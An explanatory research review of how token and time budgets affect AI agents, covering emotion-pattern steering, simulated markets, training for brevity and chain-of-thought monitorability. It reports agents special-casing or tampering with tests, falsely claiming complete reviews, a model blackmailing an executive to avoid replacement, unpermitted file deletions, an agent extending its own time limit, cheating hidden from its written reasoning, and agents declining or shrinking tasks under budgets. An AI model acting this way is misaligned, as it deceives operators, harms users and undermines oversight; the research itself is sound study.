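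### Deadlines and low stock in simulated markets

Two simulated markets come closer to ordinary commercial work, but neither isolates the effect of a hard resource cap. In *BazaarBench* (2026), agents buy and sell goods on behalf of people. Under deadline pressure, the share of completed purchases linked to a failure by the seller rose from 14% to 19%. Of the 170 such purchases under the deadline, 161 involved an item that the seller had also promised to someone else.

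Time pressure could plausibly lead a seller to promise the same item twice, but so could instructions to meet targets alone, and only the agents with a deadline received those instructions. They agreed to 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 in the group without a deadline. The rate of double promises rose by about 10 percentage points in two of the three markets but did not rise in the third, which ran mainly on GPT-5.5.

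In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), the odds that an agent sent a misaligned message, such as a false statement to a trading partner, were 58% higher when its stock was in the lowest quarter for that run. This correlation depends on who labels the messages. With labels that combined three judge models, the odds were only 10% higher, and the difference was no longer statistically clear. Even if the link is real, its cause is unclear. Agents may have lied to get stock, or they may have checked their facts less carefully when they had more problems to deal with.

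### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary only the size of an enforced cap and count how often agents cheat, for example by inventing results or writing code that recognizes the tests (special-casing). Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) come closest in *The Helpful Agent Problem*. They found that agents made fewer unreviewed changes on one another's behalf when they had fewer turns, but this could be because they had less opportunity to make them.

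*BAITBENCH* (2026) has most of what such an experiment needs. Coding agents try to improve a program's predictions until a time budget runs out. They can access the correct test answers, but the instructions forbid using them except through the official scoring program. The study compares cheating across different prompts rather than different time limits, so it doesn't show whether the budget affects cheating.

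Repeating the test with several time limits would be a start, but the limits would have to be chosen carefully. Suppose a coding agent needs about 12 calls to make an honest improvement and two to copy the answers. With a cap of 40 calls, it has no need to cheat. With a cap of 15, it can still succeed honestly if little goes wrong. With a cap of five, it can get a good score only by cheating, much like an agent whose safe tool always fails. An increase in cheating when the cap drops from 40 to 15 would therefore be more informative than one when it drops to five, because the honest route would still be open at both caps. Truncation would be unlikely to hide the increase, since even the smallest cap leaves enough calls to cheat.

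## Evidence from inside a model

Without an experiment that links caps directly to cheating, researchers can still test separately whether a shrinking budget changes anything inside a model and whether that change makes cheating more likely. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) provide some evidence on both in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose behavior gave context anxiety its name. A pattern they call "desperate" became active when the model was running low on tokens. In separate tests, strengthening that pattern made the model cheat more often.

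### Finding an emotion pattern

Inside a language model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model updates layer by layer. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that go with particular emotions. They chose 171 words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character experiences that emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations, starting from the 50th token of each story, when the emotion should be apparent. The pattern for an emotion is the difference between two averages:

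"desperate" pattern = average for "desperate" stories − average across all emotions

To reduce the influence of style and subject, the researchers also removed the main ways activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The pattern counts as active at a token if the model's activations there point in a similar direction.

The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern became more active and the "calm" pattern less active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, even though only the dose changed in the message. The words that the "desperate" pattern most directly promotes include "urgent" and "bankrupt". "Bankrupt" suggests that the pattern may partly represent running out of something, which would make its response to a low budget less surprising.

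### Steering a model

An active pattern might only accompany a behavior without causing it. To test this, researchers steer the model, which means adding the pattern to its activations while it reads or writes:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *L* × pattern

Here *L* is the average length of the activations (their overall size), the pattern has a length of one, and *α* is the steering strength. A negative *α* subtracts the pattern. The prompt stays the same, so any consistent difference in behavior comes from the steering.

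Sofroniew and colleagues first tried this on simple choices between two activities. When they added the "blissful" pattern at a strength of 0.5 while the model read about an activity, that activity's preference score rose by 212 points on average. On the Elo scale they used, which is also used to rank chess players, an increase of that size would mean the model chose the activity about 77% of the time instead of 50%.

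Steering shows that a pattern can affect behavior, but not that it does so at its natural strength. Any large enough disturbance might also change what a model does, so a good experiment also steers with random patterns for comparison.

### When the token budget ran low

The evidence about budgets is a single example from a long coding session. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, shows the "desperate" pattern activating when Claude noticed how fast it was using its token budget. That account doesn't report the budget's size or whether anything enforced it. It also includes no comparable session with tokens to spare, so the budget may not have been the only cause.

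In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust reports that the model then wrote, "I need to be efficient. Let me continue with the remaining tasks." Rust considers this a useful response, and it shows that the pattern doesn't always lead to a risky shortcut. Still, a plan to be efficient is weak evidence of efficient work. GPT 5.6 Sol also wrote that it needed to watch its budget, but soon exhausted it. In Rust's example, being efficient could also have meant doing fewer checks.

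### When the tests were impossible to pass

The evidence about cheating comes from coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to write a function that would add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The limit applied only to the function's running time, so Claude could keep trying. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" pattern rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

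Steering experiments showed that the "desperate" pattern could cause cheating. Across a set of similar tasks, strengthening this pattern made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less often.

The cheating wasn't always visible in the model's reasoning. Weakening "calm" led the model to write outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. An operator who checks only the text could therefore miss the change. Ramp found that its coding agents never mentioned their budget, but they could still have responded to it internally.

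The same pattern affected blackmail in a test where an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. The pattern spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail the executive. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and that steering the other way lowered it to zero. Because the model faced both a deadline and replacement, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

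### From a low budget to cheating

These findings suggest a chain in which a low budget activates "desperate" and "desperate" leads to cheating. The evidence for each step is as follows:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A low token budget activates "desperate" | One coding session, with no comparison |
| "Desperate" increases cheating | Steering on impossible tasks |
| A low budget increases cheating by activating "desperate" | None |

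No reported experiment has varied the budget and measured both the pattern and the cheating. Even if the first two steps are correct, the third may not follow. The agents in the steering tests could pass only by cheating, but an agent short of tokens can often still finish honestly, or can at least submit partial work.

The "desperate" pattern may also fade within a few steps of the model writing about its budget, before the agent has a chance to cheat. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion patterns mostly reflect the text the model is currently processing or about to write. They found no lasting emotional state in the activations, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation.

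### Separating scarcity from failure

Another difficulty is that failed attempts use up tokens, so failures mount as the budget shrinks. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, studied the effect of failures in three open models. They extracted a pattern they call task badness by comparing stories about work going badly with stories about work going well. The stories covered 50 tasks, such as merging code and tuning a piano, and included no cheating. The instructions ruled out emotional language.

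They then showed each model a failed test result, followed by a sentence giving the number of failures so far and the seconds the test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but a longer test time produced no comparable rise. This suggests that using more time isn't enough to activate the pattern. But the sentence included no time limit, so the experiment didn't test scarcity. The pattern may partly reflect scarcity, because the instructions for the "going badly" stories referred to limited time or resources and those for the "going well" stories did not.

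Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also extracted a desperation pattern and tested whether subtracting either pattern reduced cheating. In one kind of task, two tests contradicted each other, and the agent could pass only by tampering with them or writing code to fool them. In the second, the agent could solve a programming problem itself or call a forbidden function that returned the answer. In the third, it could copy a competitor's work, which the instructions did not clearly forbid. The table shows how often the agents cheated. Within each row, the researchers used the same subtraction strength for both patterns.

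| Model and task | No steering | Desperation subtracted | Task badness subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, contradictory tests | 97% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemma-4-31B, contradictory tests | 42% | 28% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, forbidden function | 18.7% | 10.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, competitor's work | 35% | 37% | 32% |

The Qwen result is the clearest support for Anthropic's finding outside Claude, though it comes from a single software problem. Subtracting a random pattern left Qwen's cheating unchanged. But in GPT-OSS, one of two random patterns almost eliminated cheating, apparently because the model reasoned for longer and solved more problems honestly, so the reduction in GPT-OSS is weak evidence that either pattern has a specific effect. Gemma's cheating hardly changed on the third task, perhaps because the model didn't treat copying as cheating.

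The steering was also much stronger than the natural changes in task badness. Over the ten turns before Qwen first tampered with a test, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activations. The steering that cut cheating to 39% subtracted 25% of that length, about ten times the natural rise. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural changes in task badness probably explain only part of the cheating.

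Monitoring for the pattern would also produce many false alarms. Anthropic suggests monitoring "desperate" as an early warning, but in Qwen, 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level of task badness at which cheating occurred in other runs. The rise within a run was more informative. Given one run with cheating and one without, it would identify the one with cheating about 77% of the time.

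### Measuring the link directly

Qwen's runs also show how a cap could mislead researchers who tried to fill in the missing step. Without steering, the runs that cheated typically first did so around turn 45. A hidden cap of 40 turns would have stopped more than half of them before they cheated, so a tighter cap would have seemed to make the agent more honest. When steering reduced task badness, the agent still recognized that the tests were contradictory but tried honest fixes for longer, and the runs that still cheated typically did so around turn 62.

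Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing only the steps that every run reaches. They would also need to compare the pattern after equal numbers of failures, so that the number of failures couldn't explain a difference. If tighter caps increased both the pattern and the cheating, they could then subtract the pattern under the tightest cap. If tighter caps increase cheating through this pattern, most of the extra cheating should disappear.

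The steering would have to be moderate. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the steering strength that had cut Qwen's cheating to 39%, the cheating stopped. An operator who looked only at the cheating rate would have considered this a success, but in 13 of 20 runs the agent repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed.

### Calm is not always safer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes similar patterns. In one run, the model's command-line tool returned no output. The "desperate" pattern built up across 847 attempts as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds, such as sending the output through network queries. The model finally admitted that it could not answer and apologized. In other runs, however, Anthropic saw the pattern rise before the model cheated.

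Anthropic also found that strengthening patterns related to calm can make a model more destructive. Its researchers took coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before that action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there. Strengthening the patterns for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Strengthening patterns for negative emotions, such as frustration, had the opposite effect.

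This is consistent with the results for Sonnet 4.5, because the models and tasks were different. Cheating on an impossible test usually follows repeated failures, while a careless deletion can happen because the model doesn't stop to think. But it means that operators can't assume a calmer model will be safer with a tight budget. It also suggests that a token cap might cause harm in a simpler way, because an agent that thinks less to save tokens might take more destructive actions even if "desperate" stays inactive. Anthropic did not test this.

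### Are these emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects functional emotions and stress that the effects don't imply the model feels anything. They also note that the same method could extract patterns for hunger or physical soreness, and that non-emotional features of the stories may still influence the patterns.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. They argue that emotions do more than influence what someone says. Fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and these changes persist for a while. In their view, Claude has learned to represent the concept of desperation, and this representation influences its output as any other part of the context would. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise concludes that the strongest evidence is for emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

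The steering results hold despite this criticism, because they don't depend on what a pattern is called. Anthropic also found that some patterns change how much a model deliberates, which suggests that they can affect more than the wording of its answers. But the criticism is a good reason not to predict a model's behavior from a pattern's name, as the results for "peaceful" and "relaxed" show.

Work on other models has mostly tested whether such patterns exist. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports patterns that affect behavior in models as small as 124 million parameters. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeats the first part of Anthropic's study in Llama 3.1, an open model, because Anthropic had released no code and studied only a closed model.

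*Breaking Bad* also tested whether the emotional content of Qwen's task-badness pattern matters for cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the pattern into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion patterns and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part lowered cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder at the same strength lowered it only to 70%. The emotional part included shame and frustration, and subtracting it reduced cheating more than subtracting desperation alone.

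## Reports from deployed systems

Anthropic's example of a model noticing its shrinking token budget came from a single coding session, and reports from companies that run agents for real work have a similar weakness. One clear report can show that a behavior occurs, but not how often, because people mostly write up the striking cases. It also can't show why, because usually nobody ran the same task without the resource limit. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* describes an early case from 2024, in which Sakana AI's research agent, *The AI Scientist*, sometimes tried to extend its own time limit.

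### Cognition's coding agent

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Cognition rebuilt Devin, the coding agent it sells, for the new model and described the changes in the post "Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5". As the model approached the end of its context window, it began summarizing its progress and became quicker to settle on a fix and close the task, according to passages reproduced in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Is a Very Good Model*. The context window was a limit of the model rather than a budget set by Cognition.

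Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Cognition saw the model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space. This could be sensible if space were short, but the model often had plenty left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Igbinedion and colleagues linked context anxiety to a different error, overestimating how many tokens an answer takes. Either error can make a task seem too long to finish.

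To stop the shortcuts, Cognition switched on a test version of the model with a window of one million tokens, but let Devin use only 200,000 of them. The model then behaved normally. The standard window also holds 200,000 tokens, so Devin had no more room than before. The main difference was how much room the model thought it had, which suggests that its belief about the limit caused the shortcuts.

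It is still an uncontrolled report. Cognition was changing other parts of Devin at the same time, and the test version may have differed from the standard one in more than its window. The testing was also brief. In *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, published on the day of the release, Marcu (2025) wrote that the company had been trying the model "over the past few days". Marcu also quotes Cognition's Scott Wu, who credits Sonnet 4.5 with improvements of 18% in planning and 12% in overall test scores, but these figures reflect the change of model and don't isolate the effect of the larger window.

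The remedy also removes the agent's reason to save its progress before the real limit, because the agent believes it has 800,000 more tokens than it can use. Cognition concluded that operators now have to know when the model will summarize its work unprompted and when their own software has to step in.

Later Claude models may be less prone to this. According to Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, Cognition trusted Claude Fable 5 to work through the night by July 2026, though a story published by the seller is weak evidence. The problem may not have disappeared entirely. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial collection of advice, warns that late in a long session the model occasionally ends its turn by announcing work that it hasn't done. It also recommends not showing the model how many tokens remain.

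### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's task budget feature shows Claude how many tokens it has left. The budget covers everything Claude does in response to one user message, which can take many requests to the model. As Claude works, Anthropic's servers keep adding updated countdowns, visible only to the model, to the conversation. This is meant to let Claude pace itself and finish with a summary or progress report instead of stopping in the middle of an action.

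The countdown includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and its replies, but counts each token only once. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that checks code for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Request | New text read | Text written | Budget remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

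The agent uses 19,000 tokens by this count. Nabi and colleagues counted the whole conversation again each time the model reread it, and by their method the same run would use about 36,000. An operator's bill can therefore grow faster than the countdown falls.

A task budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. A separate, enforced cap limits how much the model can write in a single response, and a response that reaches the cap breaks off. Neither setting limits spending on a whole run. Anthropic's session budgets, described earlier, do, and Avilla (2026) recommends them in *Budgets* for unattended agents that might otherwise "retry a flaky test until morning". But session budgets are part of Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which doesn't support task budgets. An operator who wants both a task budget's countdown and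 an enforced cap on the whole run has to build the cap separately.

In June 2026, Anthropic warned customers that Claude may decline a task, shrink its scope drastically, or stop early with a partial result if the task budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. Anthropic advises customers who see unexpected refusals or early stops to raise the budget before looking for other causes.

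All three responses could be good planning under a hard cap, particularly if unfinished work is worth nothing. But under an advisory budget, the agent gives up work it could have done. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the operator wanted. Someone who set a low budget to save money may be happy with a smaller job, but only if they know it's smaller. Anthropic doesn't state whether Claude tells the user what it left out.

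A mistake in the operator's software can also make the countdown fall too fast. An operator can tell the server how much budget remains, which is useful after replacing old messages with a summary. If the software subtracts past use but still sends the full conversation, the server counts the same tokens twice. In the security example, the first two requests used 11,800 tokens. Subtracting them twice would leave the countdown at about 69,200 after the third request instead of 81,000, so the agent would seem to have used 31% of its budget instead of 19%. Anthropic warns that Claude then wraps up earlier than the budget requires. As in Cognition's case, the agent economizes because it has wrong information about its limit.

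These warnings come from Anthropic's documentation, which doesn't say how often Claude responds in these ways. They are still credible evidence that it sometimes does, because Anthropic has little reason to warn customers about a problem that never occurs. They also suggest that Claude takes its countdown into account, unlike the coding agents in Ramp's experiment, which ignored theirs. But operators may rarely see these effects if they follow Anthropic's advice to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then start with a budget that 99% of those tasks would stay within.

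### Do agents report what they left out?

Shrinking a task becomes silent omission if the agent doesn't tell the user. The best evidence on this comes from agents that had enough room to do everything. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each final report with a record of what the agent had opened, counting a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent.

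In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The table shows how agents reported those incomplete reviews, for four of the models and for all 12 together:

| Model | Runs | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
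| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| All 12 models | 1,140 | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Agents misled the user in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, either by not saying the review was incomplete or by claiming to have read everything. The rate was about the same whether they had read almost nothing or nearly all the material. These reports could do harm. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

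All the files for each job fit within every model's context window, so lack of space can't explain the unread files. Silent omission is therefore common even when no limit makes it necessary, and finding it in an agent with a tight budget doesn't show that the budget caused it. But the exact rates apply only to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behavior.

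The figure is lower for ordinary work, though it covers a broader category of error. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. These included wrong counts and mistaken technical explanations as well as overstated progress. In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims, the most common type, at 32.4%, was claiming that work was complete when a required part was missing. Those claims came from cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem, so the set may overrepresent gaps that users notice easily.

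Some of these gaps are honest mistakes. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done", leaving the user's request unfulfilled. The agent that Sonthalia and colleagues saw stop after 49 items had also misjudged its job and wasn't hiding a gap. To identify silent omission, a researcher has to check whether the agent had seen evidence that something was missing.

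Agents' admissions of failure appear more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents that build other agents. Nine of the agents' final reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. An operator with limited time is therefore better off checking reports of full completion.

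Developers have begun to measure the problem in their system cards, which describe their tests of new models. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a large reduction in important omissions. But in Smyth and colleagues' test, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The tests measure different things, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a low rate on a developer's test doesn't guarantee honest reports on long reviews.

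Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to complete tasks. OpenAI said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

### When a limit ends the work

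None of these studies compared reports from runs cut off by a limit with reports from other runs, and there appears to be no such study from 2025 or 2026. We therefore don't know whether hard budgets make agents less honest about what they left out. Smyth and colleagues suggest that they could, because finishing the work uses more of the budget than claiming to have finished it. Budgets could also plausibly make agents more honest, because "I ran out of tokens" is an acceptable excuse, and an agent that can use it may admit a gap it would otherwise hide.

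A tight budget could increase the number of misleading reports even if it didn't affect honesty. In Smyth and colleagues' test, agents misled the user in 54.6% of all runs. If a cap raised the share of incomplete reviews from 67.9% to 90%, and agents disclosed gaps as rarely as before, the share of runs that misled the user would rise to about 72%. A study of budgets should therefore report the share of incomplete runs in which the agent disclosed the gap, as well as the total number of misleading reports.

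Such a study also needs agents that get to write a final report. If a cap stops the run abruptly, the agent can't disclose anything, and its silence isn't evidence of dishonesty. An operator could allow one extra turn for a summary, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) rejects this because the real limit would then be the cap plus a summary of unknown length. The paper proposes reserving part of the cap instead. If *W* is the whole cap and *r* is the reserve, then

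(*W* − *r*) for work + *r* for winding down = *W*

A coding agent with a cap of 40 calls and a reserve of four would have to stop work on its task after 36. It could use the last four to save its files and list what remains undone, so the next run wouldn't have to start over. If its report then left out the missing documentation, the operator would know the agent had had the chance to mention it.

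## Agents built or trained to work within a budget

Reserving part of a budget for a final report changes the software around an agent but not the model. Developers can also train the model to work within a limit. If every training run has the same limit, the model can learn habits suited to that limit without being shown a counter, and it may keep those habits after the limit is removed. Researchers first studied this in simpler agents trained by reinforcement learning.

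### Learning under a time limit

Training runs in reinforcement learning usually stop after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compared agents that could see how many steps remained with agents that couldn't. In the simplest task, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, but every later step in the trap loses 1 point, so the best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent can learn this plan only if it can tell which step is last.

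In another task, a car is stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place per step. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit in time. If it is one place away with one step left, it should overtake, but with two steps left it should wait once and overtake only if that fails. Waiting first gives it a 90% chance of success, compared with 88% if it overtakes immediately.

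Agents that could see the time left learned to adjust their risks to it, while agents that couldn't see it settled on a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each position. Showing an agent its deadline can therefore teach it to take a risky shortcut, which is good planning in this task because a crash scores no worse than arriving late.

Hiding the limit causes a different problem. Many learning methods estimate the value of each state and adjust the estimate after every step toward a target:

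target = reward + *γ* × estimated value of the next state

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. On the last step, the target is only the reward, because nothing follows. If the agent can't see the time left, the same state sometimes gets one target and sometimes the other, and the estimate settles on an average that is wrong for both.

Pardo and colleagues show the effect on a grid with prizes of 50 and 20 points, where the agent loses 1 point per move and the run ends after three steps. An agent that couldn't see the time left always walked toward the nearest prize, even when it was too far away. Their formula gives a square four moves from the larger prize an estimated value of at least 12 points from that prize, although the agent can't reach it in time. The agent never had the information it needed to learn about its cap, though an observer might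 conclude that it was ignoring the cap.

### Endings and interruptions

How to handle a cut-off in training depends on whether the real task has the same limit. If it does, nothing after the cut-off should count. If developers stop training runs only for convenience, the last target should still include the estimated value of what would have come next.

Pardo and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. When the cut-off counted as an ending and the robot could see the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have led to a fall if the run had continued. When the cut-off counted as an interruption, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, although its training runs lasted only a few hundred.

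The budgets of deployed agents differ in the same way. Docker's budget stop is final, while a session in Anthropic's scheme can resume after the operator raises the cap. A model that learned to treat every cut-off as final may wrap up early under both, even if the operator would have paid for more.

An agent may not need a counter to track its remaining budget. Pardo and colleagues note that if the limit never changes, knowing the time elapsed is enough. A language model can see its earlier work in the conversation, so it could roughly infer how close it is to the limit it always had in training. Whether this contributes to context anxiety is unknown.

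### Rewarding short answers

Reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct final answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) analyzes a simple model of this training in which some steps advance a solution and others, such as restating the problem, don't. It concludes that rewards that ignore length lead to overthinking, so something other than those rewards has to push the model to be brief.

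A training budget can take the form of a maximum answer length. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a score of −1 to any answer that exceeds the maximum, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer. Reaching the limit counts as the end of the attempt, so a guess within the limit scores higher than an unfinished solution.

Another source is a reward that falls as answers get longer. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a token limit stated in each prompt. The model had no counter, and exceeding the stated limit lowered its reward but didn't stop it. The reward was

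reward = correct × clip(0.5 + *α* × (limit − tokens used))

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.0003, the value they used in a related reward, a correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5. One that is 1,000 tokens shorter earns 0.8, and one that is 1,000 tokens longer earns 0.2.

This reward can discourage checking even when the limit leaves room for it. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens, and after 1,500 the model has an answer with an 80% chance of being right. Checking would use the other 500 tokens and raise that chance to 85%. A correct answer earns 0.65 at 1,500 tokens and 0.5 at 2,000, so the average reward is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 for stopping and 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for checking. An operator who pays for every token may also prefer that the model stop, but one who set the limit at 2,000 because the answer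 mattered would probably want it to check.

Such rewards have also been used beyond small research models. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the South Korean company Naver used the rewards from *L1* to train a commercial model. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another method that rewards models for leaving more of their budget unused.

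### What happens to accuracy

Training a model to reason briefly can prevent much of the accuracy loss that truncation causes. With limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the model in *L1* solved 20 to 25 percentage points more problems than the same base model with an earlier method that often cut its reasoning off midway. The *L1* model also matched a version trained with the same context window but no reward for brevity.

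Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, penalized each token more heavily on problems the model usually solved, so that it could still think at length about hard ones. On a set of standard mathematics problems, the average answer shrank from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On harder competition problems, the average answer shrank from 3,906 tokens to 2,254, and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. But the test limited answers to 4,096 tokens. The original model must often have reached that limit on the competition problems, so the higher accuracy may only mean that fewer answers were cut off.

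The trained model also used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before training. This is closer to what a good planner would do, and the model learned it without being told a budget or how difficult each problem was.

### What the model cuts first

Xiang and colleagues counted phrases associated with different kinds of reasoning, such as "verify" for checking and "wait" for backtracking. The answers they compared became 51% shorter on average:

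| Kind of phrase | Average per answer before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 7.1 | 2.4 | −66% |
| Backtracking | 34.9 | 13.3 | −62% |
| Planning | 24.0 | 10.8 | −55% |
| Setting up the problem | 17.1 | 7.9 | −54% |
| Drawing conclusions | 36.6 | 17.0 | −54% |
| Repetition | 269.3 | 125.9 | −53% |
| Exploration | 82.9 | 43.2 | −48% |

Most categories shrank proportionally about as much as the answers, and only checking and backtracking shrank clearly more. Xiang and colleagues instead emphasize the drop in repetition, which is the largest in absolute terms, and describe planning as relatively preserved.

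Aggarwal and Welleck found a similar pattern. Relative to length, words for checking and self-correction were about half as frequent in 512-token answers as in 4,096-token answers, while most words for exploration were more frequent. In *AALC* (2025), checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and listing cases all became less common as answers got shorter. *AALC* attributes the savings mainly to removing redundant reasoning. Accuracy in mathematics stayed steady, which supports this, but the counts can't show whether a particular check was unnecessary.

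A small test outside mathematics suggests that training a model to give shorter answers can make it skip checks it needs. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with a reward that favored shorter correct answers. Before and after training, they asked it how many spelling errors were in a 2,500-token text that contained one. Before training, the model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. Afterward, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found no errors.

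This is a risky shortcut in a task with no stated budget. The model took it at the start of its reasoning, so it wasn't reacting to tokens running out. When prompted to work step by step, it went back to checking every word. The evidence is limited to one text and 100 attempts per model. The baseline was the model before any extra training, so some of the change may come from the mathematics training rather than the length penalty.

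If the penalty was responsible, a habit of brevity carried over from mathematics to proofreading. Other trained habits have transferred less well. Wang and Xu's model learned to save its choices in a game but not when building tools, and the model that Lin and colleagues trained to estimate costs lost most of that skill on new kinds of tasks.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tries to preserve useful checks by penalizing only the text after the first correct answer. The penalty therefore applies to checks that confirm a correct answer but not to those that fix a mistake. Because the result of a check can't be known beforehand, the penalty still discourages checking when the model is fairly confident.

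### Whether shorter reasoning is harder to follow

Operators often read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch misconduct. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish two properties that a reader needs the reasoning to have: legibility, meaning a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Shorter reasoning could plausibly be more legible but have less coverage.

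Some evidence suggests that moderately shortening a model's reasoning makes it easier to oversee. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats length, repetition and backtracking as making reasoning less legible, and cites evidence that wordy reasoning is harder for weaker models to oversee. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer reasoning during training may reduce gains in monitorability, even when performance rises.

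Feron and a co-author tested whether models report what influenced their answers. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. Models trained with a stronger length penalty were more likely to write that they had relied on the hint. The difference remained among answers of similar length, so shorter answers alone didn't explain it.

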